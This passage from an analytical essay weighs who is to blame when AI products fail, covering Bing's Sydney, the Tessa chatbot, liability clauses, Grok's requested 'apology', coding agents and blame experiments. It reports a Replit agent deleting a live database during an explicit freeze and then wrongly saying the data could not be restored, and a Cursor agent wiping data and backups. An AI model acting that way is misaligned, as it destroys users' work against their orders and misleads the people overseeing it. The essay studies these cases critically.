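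OpenAI may have warned Microsoft too. In June 2023 The Wall Street Journal reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had cautioned Microsoft about "the perils of rushing" its technology into Bing before training it further. The quoted phrase comes from an account that HKCERT carries. TheWrap's *Microsoft Ignored OpenAI’s Warnings of Fast-Tracking AI Tech Into Bing (Report)* and Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing* repeat the claim but rely on the same Journal report, so they add no independent support. Business Standard cites the Journal report for a possible motive for haste, Microsoft employees' worry that ChatGPT would draw attention away from the new Bing.

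If the Journal's sources were right, OpenAI, which knew the model best, had warned Microsoft. The warning would also be awkward for OpenAI, because it supplied a model that it thought needed more training and its chief executive then helped present the product. American courts sometimes excuse a supplier that has warned a knowledgeable business customer, as when a chemical maker warns a factory it sells to. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft would determine whether it could have withheld the model.

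The evidence about a skipped safety review is stronger. In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times that some staff believed Microsoft had put a new version of GPT-4 into Bing before testing it properly. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) noted Microsoft's denial and found the whistleblowers' complaints rather thin. According to Warren and Trahan (2024), two members of the US Congress who cite the Times, Microsoft then admitted that it had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India in 2022 before a safety board had approved the model. A company has little reason to make such an admission falsely, especially after denying it.

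Warren and Trahan call the board OpenAI's. But Microsoft (2023), in its submission for the British government's AI Safety Summit, described a joint Microsoft-OpenAI Deployment Safety Board, whose processes dated from 2021 and covered reviews before "first release or downstream deployment". If this was the same board, Microsoft bypassed a review it had helped set up. Warren and Trahan addressed their letter to Altman and asked whether OpenAI had changed its process since Microsoft's admission. It was fair to ask OpenAI this, because a joint review offers little protection if one partner can skip it without the other noticing or objecting.

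It is unclear which model Gupta was talking to. The test of GPT-4 and Gupta's complaint both date from 2022, but Microsoft mentioned only "earlier models" in its statement about Sydney. Microsoft could therefore have known about Sydney's hostility from the complaint, but the complaint does not show that GPT-4 produced it.

The trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in 2026 did little to clear this up. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified on 7 May that the company had become more focused on commercial products, and the former director Natasha McCauley testified by video that the board had doubted Altman's word. Piedmont Exedra's report of that day in court does not mention the Indian test. Musk's lawyer contended that Altman had released another model, GPT-4 Turbo, without a safety review, but only asked an expert witness to assume that this was true.

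KTVU's *Live updates* reports that the jury decided on 18 May that Musk had sued too late, and that the judge adopted the verdict and dismissed his claims. Microsoft was also a defendant, accused of helping OpenAI betray its charitable purpose, but nobody asked the jury to decide who was to blame for Sydney.

### Why OpenAI attracted less blame

Most of the criticism in February 2023 was about Microsoft's chatbot, its launch and the company's fixes, or about the chatbot, Sydney, as though it were a bad-tempered person. Reporters knew that OpenAI was involved. Fortune called the product "ChatGPT-powered Bing" in its headlines, and in one of them described both companies as "racing to reassure the public".

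The most obvious reason is that the chatbot was on Microsoft's website, under the name of a Microsoft product. Microsoft also did most of the explaining. OpenAI published a statement on 16 February, in the middle of the episode, but according to Mollman's account it covered how OpenAI trained ChatGPT and what the company was doing about political bias. It offered little explanation of why Bing had declared its love for a journalist.

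The public didn't know at first which model Bing used. The Decoder guessed in February that it was GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT. Microsoft confirmed only in mid-March that testers had been talking to an early version of GPT-4, as Fortune (2023) reported. Until then, someone who had found ChatGPT polite could reasonably conclude that Microsoft had changed the model for the worse. Some outside observers suspected that Microsoft had taken the model from OpenAI at an early stage and fine-tuned it separately, which would have made Microsoft responsible for more of the chatbot's behaviour.

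Microsoft had also had an earlier chatbot failure, Tay, which Mollman, Prakash and Semafor all mentioned. OpenAI had no comparable embarrassment. The name Sydney gave people a third party to blame. Prakash wrote in a headline that the limits were planned because the bot "gets emotional if it works for too long", which leaves out both companies' decisions.

Blaming Microsoft more than OpenAI seems right, though some of the evidence for it came out only after that February. Microsoft chose the launch date, wrote the system prompt and set no early limit on conversations. It had complaints from its own trial, and it later admitted starting one test without the required approval. OpenAI deserves some blame for the model's tendency to turn hostile. How much depends on who did the last stage of training and on what OpenAI told Microsoft.

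### Tessa and the upgrade that NEDA says it never heard about

The National Eating Disorders Association said nobody had told it about an upgrade that let its chatbot, Tessa, generate new replies. Cass, the vendor, said the contract covered the upgrade.

Both could be right, because a contract can allow a vendor to improve its service without requiring it to announce each improvement. Subscription software companies often work this way so that they can update every customer at once. This is mostly harmless for a calendar, but Tessa's original script was a list of replies that a clinician could read in full before any patient saw them, and the upgrade made that check impossible.

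The contract therefore matters less than Cass suggested. It may have entitled Cass to make the change, but Cass knew it was making the change and knew that the users were people at risk of eating disorders. It could easily have told the charity in a short email. If it did, it could have ended the argument by producing that email.

The charity has a smaller share of the blame. People trusted Tessa because the charity recommended it, and few of them would have heard of Cass. A charity can't be expected to inspect a vendor's code, but its staff could have asked Tessa about losing weight every month or so and read the answer. Sharon Maxwell, the user who reported Tessa's dieting advice, found the problem without any special access. The charity could also have asked for a contract clause requiring its approval before Cass made any change to how Tessa produced replies.

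Tessa and Bing differ in who had the relevant information. Microsoft, the deployer of Bing, had received the complaints and could change the system, so it was the natural party to blame. In Tessa's case, the vendor controlled the upgrade and, according to the charity, was the only one that knew about it. Bing therefore doesn't show that the deployer is always mainly at fault.

### How contracts move the loss

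A contract binds only the parties to it, so no agreement between the charity and Cass could have signed away Maxwell's rights. But a contract between two companies can determine which of them bears the cost after one has paid a customer, and the outcome often has little to do with which was more at fault.

Developers usually start with a *usage policy*, which lists what customers may not do with the model or may do only on certain conditions. A deployer that breaks the policy can lose its access to the model and whatever protection the contract offered. In the Raine case, OpenAI cited its rules against a teenager who had probably never read them. The same argument is stronger against a business, which can reasonably be expected to read the terms before it builds a product on the model.

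A *disclaimer* removes promises that the law might otherwise read into a contract. Under OpenAI's consumer terms, for instance, people use ChatGPT at their "sole risk". In contracts with businesses, developers commonly supply the model "as is" and leave the customer to check its output. If the developer has never promised accuracy, a false answer is not a breach of contract, however much damage it does.

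A *liability cap* sets the most one party can owe the other. In recent years, OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard business terms have tied the cap to what the customer paid over the previous twelve months. Large customers can sometimes negotiate a higher one. A small deployer's cap may be tiny, because access to a model costs little compared with the harm one bad answer can do. Cass provided Tessa for free, so a cap based on payments, with no minimum, would have been zero.

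An *indemnity* is a promise to cover another party's losses if an outsider makes a claim. In late 2023, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all offered business customers indemnities against copyright claims over their models' output. This protection was valuable to a publisher or an advertising agency, but it didn't help a company whose chatbot had given dangerous advice. A deployer can also promise the developer that it will cover claims arising from its own application. If an injured user then sues the developer, the developer can recover its losses from the deployer.

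To see how these clauses work together, suppose a chain of garden centres in England pays a vendor £500 a month for a chatbot built on another firm's model. A customer asks whether a paving sealant is safe to use next to a fish pond. The chatbot says it is, and his koi die. The chain pays him £9,000 for the fish and spends £3,000 on lawyers, so it loses £12,000.

The chain first looks at the vendor's indemnity, which doesn't cover the dead fish because it applies only to intellectual property claims. It then finds a promise that the chatbot will answer product questions only from documents the chain has uploaded. The chain finds from the logs that none of these documents mentions ponds and that the model made up its answer, so the vendor has broken its promise. If the chain had uploaded a data sheet that wrongly called the sealant safe for fish, the chatbot would have worked as promised,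 and a claim based on that promise would fail.

The vendor replies that the contract excludes "indirect" losses and that a payment to a customer is indirect. The chain answers that having to compensate customers is the most ordinary result of bad product advice. Suppose that the chain wins this argument. Its recovery is then

R = min(L, C − P)

where L is the loss, C is the cap and P is whatever the vendor has already paid under that cap. With a cap of twelve months' fees, C is £6,000. The vendor has paid nothing so far, so R is £6,000 and the chain bears the other half of its loss.

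The vendor can't pass its £6,000 on to the model's developer, because the developer disclaimed any promise of accuracy and so didn't breach their contract. The cap on the developer's liability to the vendor may be quite high, since the vendor buys access for many clients, but the cap only matters if there is a breach. The chain and the vendor therefore bear £6,000 each, and the developer pays nothing, even though its model produced the false sentence.

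The chain loses much more if the chatbot repeats the mistake, as chatbots tend to do when many people ask the same question. Fifty customers with the same loss would cost the chain £600,000. The cap applies to the year's claims combined, so the chain would still recover only £6,000, or 1 per cent. Once the first claim has used up the cap, the vendor has little financial reason to fix the chatbot quickly, so the chain has a strong reason to switch it off after the first loss.

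English law puts some limits on these clauses. A cap in one business's standard terms has to be reasonable, and the chain could argue that £6,000 is unreasonable given what the chatbot was for. If the advice had injured the customer himself, the vendor could not have used a contract term to limit its liability to him for its own negligence. He could have sued the vendor for the full amount if he could show that it owed him a duty of care. The two companies could still have agreed which of them would bear the cost.

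## Presenting the chatbot itself as the culprit

The garden centres, the vendor and the developer could argue with one another about who was to blame for the dead fish. A news report about a similar failure might mention only the chatbot and leave out the companies that deployed, sold and developed it. Writers can make a product look like a wrongdoer through word choice alone, without claiming that it has a mind.

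### How a sentence turns a product into a wrongdoer

The simplest way to present the chatbot as the culprit is to make it the subject of the sentence. "The chatbot gave dangerous advice" is true in the same sense as "the brakes failed", but people know that brakes have a maker and a mechanic. Because a chatbot converses, it can seem to need no further explanation.

The choice of verb can imply that a chatbot acted with intent. "Deleted" only describes an event, but "lied" implies that the chatbot knew the truth and wanted to hide it, and "went rogue" implies that it chose to abandon a duty. *Deanthropomorphising NLP* (2022) discusses a milder case, from a Washington Post report on Google's language model LaMDA and the Google engineer Blake Lemoine. The Post wrote that the AI "was able to change Lemoine's mind". This wording can suggest that LaMDA tried to persuade him, although things without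 intentions, such as the weather, can also change someone's mind.

A personal name, such as Sydney, lets a writer describe a failure without mentioning the company. A first-person apology from the chatbot does the most to make it look like the culprit, because the "I" in "I'm sorry" seems to refer to someone who has confessed.

*AnthroScore* (2024) proposes a way to measure such language. The method is to blank out the name of a technology in a sentence and use a language model to estimate whether a human pronoun or a non-human one fits the gap better. The score is

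A = log(P_human / P_non-human)

so a positive score means that the sentence treats the technology more like a person. News headlines about AI scored higher than research abstracts. "Say", "beat" and "fool" were among the typical verbs in high-scoring headlines, while "develop", "use" and "build", which mostly describe what people do with a technology, were typical of low-scoring ones.

A high score doesn't prove that readers blame the machine. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) warned of an "accountability shift" from developers to the system, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that companies could evade blame by attributing failures to their AI "agent". Both papers describe a risk without measuring how often it occurs. In experiments reported in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026),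 participants still held developers causally responsible when the AI had the leading role. But those participants had read about a developer, and someone who sees only a headline may not have.

### Grok's "apology"

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress the people in photographs. Grok posted the results publicly. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) puts the number of sexualised images of women at 1.8 million or more. *Grok, ‘Censorship,’ & the Collapse of Accountability* (DiResta and Szóka, 2026) describes the images as far more explicit than those from the average accessible AI model.

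One image, from 28 December, showed two young girls in sexualised clothing. A user then told Grok to "write a heartfelt apology note that explains what happened". The note expressed deep regret, mentioned "a failure in safeguards" and ended "Sincerely, Grok". The Hill's *Musk's AI chatbot Grok apologizes after generating sexualized image of young girls* mentions that a user had asked for the apology, but only at the end of a long sentence.

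Another user asked Grok for "a defiant non-apology". Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026) reproduces Grok's reply, which dismissed the image as "just pixels" and suggested that anyone upset by it should log off. A reporter who saw only this reply could have written, on equally good evidence, that Grok was unrepentant.

Reuters relied on other posts by Grok. *Grok says safeguard lapses led to images of ‘minors in minimal clothing’* (Mishra and Sriram, 2026) quoted one that read "we've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them". The "we" made it sound like a press release. When Reuters emailed xAI for comment, the company replied "Legacy Media Lies". CTV News asked whether a spokesperson or an AI had written Grok's statement and received the same reply.

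Reuters could have made the company the subject of its headline: "xAI won't explain why its chatbot made sexualised images of minors for users". The original headline implies that somebody investigated the problem and found a cause. The rewrite avoids that implication and leaves out the "safeguard lapses", because their only source was text that Grok had generated. It also mentions the users who asked for the images and describes the images more plainly, since "minors in minimal clothing" was Grok's phrase too.

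By 4 January, according to the news agency PTI, Musk had posted that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. X said it would remove such material and permanently suspend accounts. Musk and X were blaming the user, as OpenAI did with its misuse defence in the Raine case. Someone who had read only the headlines about Grok being sorry would have got nearly the opposite impression.

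There was also little sign of an urgent fix. Techdirt cites a Wired review that counted at least 90 images of women in swimsuits or various states of undress in under five minutes on 6 January. X announced restrictions only on 15 January, and SiliconANGLE's *After backlash, X restricts Grok from generating sexualized images of real people* (2026) reports that they applied where such images were illegal. By then the British regulator Ofcom had opened an investigation, and Bloomberg's *Musk’s X Probed by UK Over Grok’s Thousands of Sexualized Images* (2026) identifies X as the target.

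In *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient* (2026), the journalist Parker Molloy objected that such headlines let the chatbot "take the fall" while Musk and his executives escaped scrutiny. In *Is anyone going to take accountability for this*, Lorenz (2026) compared the practice to quoting Google's search results as a statement from Google. Lorenz also quoted the technology journalist Casey Newton, who had some sympathy for reporters with no other response to print. The lack of another response explains the mistake, but xAI's refusal to answer was itself news. Reuters later changed its headline.

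The critics' argument doesn't depend on the claim that Grok isn't sentient, though they rely on it heavily. No newspaper would report an apology that a stranger had dictated to a junior employee as the employer's admission of fault, even though the employee is sentient. In the newsrooms' favour, several headlines included Musk's name, so readers could at least tell whose chatbot it was.

### The Replit agent and the chief executive

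Grok's text was about images that other people had asked for, but in July 2025 an AI agent did something its user had expressly forbidden. An agent can take actions, such as running commands on a computer, as well as write. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with an agent made by Replit. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database covering more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies during a freeze on all changes. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent produced the sentence "This was a catastrophic failure on my part", and Fortune used most of that sentence in its headline.

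Lemkin had nicknamed the agent "Replie". In *Replit’s AI Agent Wipes Company’s Codebase During Vibecoding Session*, Gil wrote that the agent "went 'rogue'" and tried to cover its tracks. Tom's Hardware reports that the agent had already written an apology email, at Lemkin's request, before it deleted the database.

The Stack instead blamed the CEO who was using the tool, beginning its report with "A vibe-coding CEO managed to delete the production database". Vibe coding means building software by describing it to an AI in ordinary language. Like "Replie went rogue", this wording leaves out Replit's part in the deletion.

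The accusation of lying mostly concerned the agent's later claim that Lemkin could not restore the data. He then restored it. SaaStr calls this deception in its account of the incident, but also reports that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. The agent may simply have generated a plausible answer to a question it had no information about. Lemkin also accused the agent of making up data, which missing documentation would not explain.

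SaaStr's description of the set-up is more useful than the word "lied". Replit kept test data and live data in a single database, so an agent that was experimenting could destroy real records. Lemkin had given eleven warnings in capital letters, but Replit had no way to enforce a freeze, so the warnings were only more text for the model to process. SaaStr accepts some fault for not realising that test and live data shared a database. As is usual, the case involved a developer (Anthropic, which made the underlying models), a deployer (Replit) and a user (Lemkin).

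Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion was "Unacceptable and should never be possible". NDTV called his post an apology and reported that he also promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation. Replit began separating test databases from live ones and working on a mode in which users could plan with the agent without risking their code. Masad's post was much less contrite than the agent's message, but he had the authority to change the product.

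In a similar case in April 2026, the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the data and backups of PocketOS, a platform for car rental businesses, in nine seconds, according to the Freedom of the Press Foundation. Asked why, it generated "I violated every principle I was given". The founder, Jer Crane, called his account *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, but he went on to blame "systemic failures" at two vendors. The Foundation attributed the deletion partly to the decision to give the agent access to live code, which people at PocketOS had made.

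### What users make of a chatbot's apology

Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Sorry Now*, tested how people respond to apologies from chatbots. They started from the philosopher Nick Smith's twelve features of a full apology, which include an accurate record of the facts, the standing to accept blame, sincere intentions and a commitment to reform. Grok's note does badly by this standard, because Grok had no standing to accept blame for xAI, addressed a "community" rather than the girls, and could not commit anyone to reform.

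The experiment compared three kinds of apology. A *rote* apology was a bare "I'm sorry", an *explanatory* one added a cause, and an *empathic* one described the effect on the user. The 162 participants, recruited online, read conversations in which a chatbot had failed a fictional user called Alice by suggesting nursing or teaching to her because of her sex, inventing an academic reference, or getting the time of a booking wrong. Participants saw two apologies at a time and chose the better one. The same correction followed both apologies.

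Ashktorab and colleagues ranked the apologies with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each option a strength s and takes the probability that people prefer i to j as

P(i over j) = s_i / (s_i + s_j)

An apology with twice the strength of another should be chosen over it two times in three. Overall, across 1,326 choices, explanatory apologies ranked first, empathic ones second and rote ones last. The differences were clear for the wrong booking time. In the sexism case, empathic apologies ranked first, and the explanatory version, which blamed the training data, did not clearly beat a bare "I'm sorry" (p = 0.333). For the invented reference, no apology was reliably better than another. The smallest p-value was 0.040, and the researchers required less than about 0.017 because they made three comparisons.

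Participants mostly did not think chatbots were responsible for what they do. On average, they rated chatbots' control over their own actions and the consequences at 2.53 out of 7. In their written explanations, 39.49 per cent described chatbots as mere code, 30.77 per cent pointed to the humans behind or using them, and 30.26 per cent said a machine without consciousness could not be accountable. These categories overlap slightly, and the question was about chatbots in general, so the figures don't show who participants thought had wronged Alice.

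Participants who saw less agency in chatbots were more likely to choose the empathic apology, which suggests that people can prefer a warm apology without believing that anyone is sorry. However, 12.39 per cent of participants who rejected an explanatory apology said that it made excuses or shifted the blame.

The mistakes were mild, the chatbot always corrected them, and Alice was always satisfied. The researchers didn't test apologies for failures as serious as a deleted database or a sexualised photograph. They also didn't compare the chatbot's apology with one from the company, which matters most for Grok and Replit.

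### Whether a model can deserve blame

All this assumes that blaming the model is a mistake. Philosophers usually hold that someone deserves blame only if they had control over what they did, understood it, and can answer for it by explaining, defending or disowning it.

The Replit agent comes closer to meeting these conditions than a falling rock does. It issued the command even though its input included an instruction not to, and it later accurately described what it had violated. It does worst on answering for the act, because its explanation was that it had "panicked", and a model can generate a believable explanation of a past action whether or not it describes the actual cause. Grok's two notes do even worse on this condition, since a person who was sorry or defiant on request would not be answering for anything.

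Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models cannot meet such conditions. In this view, a responsible agent can make commitments, which requires thoughts that mean something to the agent and the ability to regard its actions as its own. A thermometer that shows the wrong temperature has malfunctioned but has not made a mistake, because the reading means something only to the people who look at it. Keshet thinks the same is true of a model's output. Keshet also argues that models do not choose their words, because they usually draw each one partly at random.

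The point about randomness is correct but proves little. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 70 per cent and "no" 30 per cent. Chance determines which answer is drawn, but the model calculated those probabilities, and a defender of machine agency would look for reasons in that calculation. Keshet also writes that sampling plays no part in training, which is wrong for models that learn from rewards for their own sampled answers. The thermometer comparison is the better argument. But a thermometer can't discuss its reading, and it is hard to say what evidence would show whether words mean anything to a model.

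If models can't deserve blame, some failures may fall into a culpability gap, an idea with roots in Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). Ordinarily, the operator is responsible for a machine that works as its manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible for one that doesn't. The manual gives the operator control by telling her what to expect. But some machines change their own rules while in use. Matthias imagines a lift that learns from a building's traffic and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the lift will keep average waiting times low, but it could not have predicted this wait. Matthias calls this a responsibility gap because nobody had enough control to be fairly blamed.

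In a footnote, however, Matthias concedes that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning, though he calls this "a different point". For chatbots, the company's responsibility for what it releases is the main issue. Microsoft could not have predicted each of Tay's tweets, but it chose to let strangers dictate them. Most current chatbots also fit his description less well than Tay did, because their weights don't change as people talk to them. They are still unpredictable, but the company could test the same model before releasing it.

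*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that today's agents also create a responsibility gap, because users, developers and deployers all lack complete control over them. But blame doesn't require complete control. We blame dog owners who leave the gate open, though they don't have complete control over their dogs either. Replit could not dictate each command its agent ran, but it could have kept the agent away from live data, as it soon did.

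Keshet argues that responsibility stays with designers, deployers, users and institutions. This doesn't follow from the claim that models can't be responsible, since Matthias accepts much the same claim and concludes that sometimes nobody is responsible. A better reason to turn to companies is that they decide what to release, earn money from it, hold the records and can change the product. That is reason enough to make a company explain and repair a failure, even if it has done nothing wrong, like the council with the waste chatbot.

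Sometimes there is no company to hold responsible. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) notes that an agent may keep operating after its owner dies, or that its owner may hide behind anonymous shell companies. These cases are the best argument for finding some way to hold the agent itself accountable, though that need not mean it is morally to blame. They have little bearing on Grok, whose owner is well known.

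Others think a sufficiently agent-like system could deserve blame. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) reports their view that an AI with a complex enough organisation could in principle have the necessary rationality, interactivity and normative judgment. *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021) makes the common comparison with corporations, but a model has no members to act on criticism and no money to pay for the harm.

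Blaming a model would be more justified if it kept its commitments when users pressed it to drop them, gave explanations that matched what had caused its actions, and behaved differently after criticism. Researchers could test for all three without first settling whether the model was conscious. Grok failed the first test with its pair of notes, and the Replit agent failed the third because its early apology was followed by the deletion. These results cover only two products in 2025 and 2026, so they don't show that no model could pass.

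Even if a model deserved blame, that would not excuse the company. A bank clerk who steals from the vault deserves blame, but the manager who gave him the keys after eleven warnings had failed may deserve it too.

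## How people divide blame in experiments

People may blame a model whether or not it can deserve blame. Researchers have tested this by giving people short stories in which an AI does harm and asking how much each party is at fault. The answers depend mostly on what the user asked the AI to do, but also on how the researchers put the question.

### Who chose the crime

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, by María Victoria Carro and David Lagnado, reports five studies that use versions of one story. A user, Henry Brown, asks a popular AI system to "generate money quickly". The AI works out for itself that the best way is to hack hundreds of accounts at Zonda National Bank, and the bank and its clients lose millions of dollars. Participants rated Brown and the AI separately, from 0 to 100, on how much each had caused the loss, how much blame each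 deserved and how well each could have foreseen it. They also judged how likely the loss would have been without each one's contribution.

In Study 1, 50 people rated the AI's blame at 78.4 on average and Brown's at 45. The ratings didn't have to add up to 100, so a participant could blame both fully. The AI also scored higher for causing the loss (80.4 against 42.2) and even for being able to foresee it (67.9 against 38.1). Of the participants' explanations for their ratings, 26 per cent mentioned intent or foreseeability, 20 per cent autonomy and 18 per cent a broken norm.

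Study 2 varied what Brown asked for, and about 160 people each read one of three versions. When Brown told the AI to get the money by breaking into the bank, participants blamed him far more than the AI (86.7 against 47.4). When he asked only for money, as in Study 1, they blamed the AI more (73.7 against 49.7). In the last version, Brown told the AI about his political ambitions without asking for anything, and it decided by itself to seek money and influence. Participants still blamed him (49.4), though less than the AI (73.2).

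Oddly, Brown got the same average rating for talking about his plans as for asking the AI to make money. But participants disagreed widely. The standard deviation of his ratings was about 35 points, slightly more than if participants had picked numbers at random, so some must have blamed him heavily for confiding in the AI while others hardly blamed him at all.

In Study 3, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles. The AI told Brown to generate money quickly, and he decided to hack the bank. A new group of participants rated his blame at 93.9 and the AI's at 25.9. The AI had received 73.7 for making the same decision after the same vague instruction, so people judged the human more harshly. When the AI ordered the hack and Brown carried it out, they again blamed him more, at 87.1 against 57.3.

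Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI as less free to refuse than a human. This seems right for the version in which the AI gives the order, because a man whose chatbot tells him to rob a bank can end the chat. Their suggestion also means that a high blame rating for an AI doesn't show that people think of it as a person. They may blame it as the thing that went wrong and still expect less of it than of Brown.

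### What changes when the story includes a developer

Study 4 added the company that developed the AI. In the version where Brown asked only for money, the developer had failed to run adequate security tests, which experts said could have revealed the problem. Participants now blamed the developer most.

| Average blame, 0 to 100 | User | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| User asks only for money, no developer in the story | 49.7 | 73.7 | – |
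| User asks only for money, developer tested too little | 36.4 | 68.5 | 82.2 |
| User orders the hack, no developer in the story | 86.7 | 47.4 | – |
| User orders the hack, developer ignored its own test results | 87.5 | 49.2 | 77.8 |

When Brown had asked only for money, adding a careless developer lowered his blame rating by 13 points. That drop was only just statistically significant (p = 0.044, against the usual cut-off of 0.05), and the AI's smaller drop was not significant. When Brown had ordered the hack, adding the developer hardly changed either rating. A careless developer therefore seems to reduce the blame on a user who meant no harm, but not on one who ordered the crime.

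This result is uncertain. Carro and Lagnado found no significant difference when they tested directly whether the developer's presence had lowered Brown's blame more than the AI's. They were also comparing groups recruited for separate studies, and they had changed Brown's behaviour. In the new version, he left the AI running while he went grocery shopping, although the developer expected users to supervise it. That change should have raised his blame, so the developer's presence may have lowered it by more than 13 points.

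The developer's own rating was about 80 in both versions. In one, it had found during testing that the AI could suggest attacks on banks, and had released it anyway to beat its competitors. In the other, it had not tested enough to find out. If people are not much harder on a company that knew of the danger, a company gains little public sympathy by avoiding tests so that it can plead ignorance. The comparison isn't entirely fair, however, because the version in which the developer knew also included a criminal, who may have drawn some of the blame.

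The version in which Brown orders the hack resembles the Grok case, where users asked for the sexualised images and Elon Musk threatened them with consequences. Participants who read this version would probably have agreed that those users deserve blame. But they also rated the developer's blame at 77.8, so they would still have blamed xAI.

Study 5 had no developer, but its story split the AI into a language model that planned the hack and an "agentic tool" that carried it out. When Brown had asked only for money, participants rated the tool's blame at 79.3, the language model's at 69.9 and Brown's at 28.2. Brown's rating was down from 49.7 in Study 2, although he had done the same thing in both studies. Splitting the AI gave participants another thing to blame, and a defendant's lawyer could try the same with a detailed diagram of the system.

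Replit's coding agent had a similar structure, with Anthropic's models inside a product that Replit had built to run commands. People might therefore blame the part that Replit built more than Anthropic's models. But Carro and Lagnado didn't ask about the companies behind the two components, and none of their five studies included a deployer separate from the developer.

### Blaming the company or its model

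*The Siren Song of LLMs* reports interviews with 34 mostly young people about eleven manipulative chatbot replies, each shown next to a neutral one. When a chatbot posed as a licensed mental health counsellor, 22 participants blamed the company, eight blamed the model, two blamed the user and two blamed nobody. When a chatbot produced academic references that seemed to be made up, 13 blamed the model, 11 the company and two the user.

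The researchers found that people who saw a reply as deceptive often attributed it to deliberate design, while participants were more likely to blame the model or the user when the behaviour seemed normal. A fake counselling licence looks like somebody's decision, but an invented reference looks like a fault in how the model works. One participant thought that some strange behaviour might just be a "technical issue". Treating invented references as faults somewhat understates companies' responsibility, because companies know that language models invent references and can warn users or have software check each one.

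When a chatbot flattered its user, six participants blamed the user, saying that people shouldn't trust a chatbot blindly. Another participant said that a disclaimer put the company in a "grey area". If many people think this way, a warning under the chat window could protect a company's reputation without making its chatbot safer. The study included only 34 interviews, so it can't show how common this view is.

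Earlier experiments have given mixed results on whether people blame the AI instead of its makers. *Attributions of Morality and Mind to Artificial Intelligence after Real-World Moral Violations* (Shank and DeSanti, 2018) used seven events from the news, such as an AI beauty-contest judge that chose mostly light-skinned winners. The study varied whether the story included the violation. When it did, participants attributed more wrongness to the AI, but no more to the organisation, the programmer or the users. Even then, only 43.5 per cent were sure that a moral violation had occurred.

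Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, found nearly the opposite using stories based on real incidents, including a photo app that labelled pictures of Black people as gorillas. In the first study, 180 people divided 100 per cent of the responsibility among four parties. On average they gave the programmer 40.5 per cent, the company 34.8, the government 16.9 and the AI 7.8.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from the studies asking different questions. Joo's participants had to take every point they gave the AI from somebody else, whereas Carro and Lagnado's rated each party separately and could give the AI 68.5 and the developer 82.2. Shank and DeSanti measured how much a violation raised each party's wrongness rating, so their results are little guide to which party ended up with the highest rating. Carro and Lagnado's developer also had a specific failing. Its high rating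 therefore contradicts Shank and DeSanti less than it seems to, and suggests that people readily blame a company when they know what it did wrong.

Joo also tested whether people blame an AI more when it seems to have a mind. In the second study, some participants read about a fictional AI called Tay, "a tall 30-year-old male" who liked hiking and had a dog. They rated the AI's fault at 3.03 out of 7, while participants who read about a nameless AI rated it at 2.36. They also rated the company's fault slightly higher, at 6.04 against 5.63, though that difference wasn't significant.

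In the third study, 101 people again divided 100 per cent of the blame, this time for an AI that had shown violent videos to a three-year-old. Calling the AI Tony and giving it a guitar raised its share from 5.8 to 10.2 per cent and lowered the company's from 29.5 to 23.2 per cent. Joo describes this shift as scapegoating, but it appeared only when the shares had to total 100. Both p-values were also just under 0.05 on one-tailed tests, which count a difference only in the predicted direction, and neither result would have been significant on the stricter two-tailed test. The evidence that a human-like persona attracts blame to the AI is decent, but the evidence that it protects the company is much weaker.

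### Where the AI's share goes

People can blame a machine and still expect a company to pay. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) treats attitudes towards blaming a system separately from judgments about its designers and users, according to a summary in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026). The summary also describes a second 2023 survey that Lima worked on. Participants held both developers and users responsible for harm by machines but expected developers to pay more.

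A court that divides fault in percentages must make them add up to 100, as in Joo's first and third studies, but it can't assign any fault to the AI, because the AI isn't a legal person. The surveys above leave out this restriction. Nguyen and colleagues asked what happens to the share that jurors would have given the AI.

They recruited 199 Americans as mock jurors, each of whom judged two of four stories. The victim lost $100,000 in every story.

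- A fan clones an influencer's voice with several programs, one of them an AI, and shares recordings in which she seems to have been kidnapped. A scammer plays one to her husband, who pays a ransom. Nobody knows which program made it.
- A man with a kidney condition gets a diet plan from an AI through a friend, who suggests adding a weekly fast. He ignores the AI's warning to see a doctor, and the fasting puts him in hospital.
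- An editor uploads a novelist's unpublished manuscript to an AI, which later reproduces long excerpts for strangers. The novelist loses a book deal.
- A restaurant owner asks an AI to fix a slow website. It deletes data from a shared server, most of it belonging to an electronics shop.

Nguyen and colleagues call the company behind the AI the deployer, though in all four stories it had also developed the system. They first taught participants a simplified test for negligence, which required, among other things, that the harm be foreseeable. In Phase 1, participants divided the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI. In Phase 2, they learned that an AI is not a legal person and divided the fault again among the other three. In Phase 3, they learned how the law turns percentages of fault into money and divided the fault once more.

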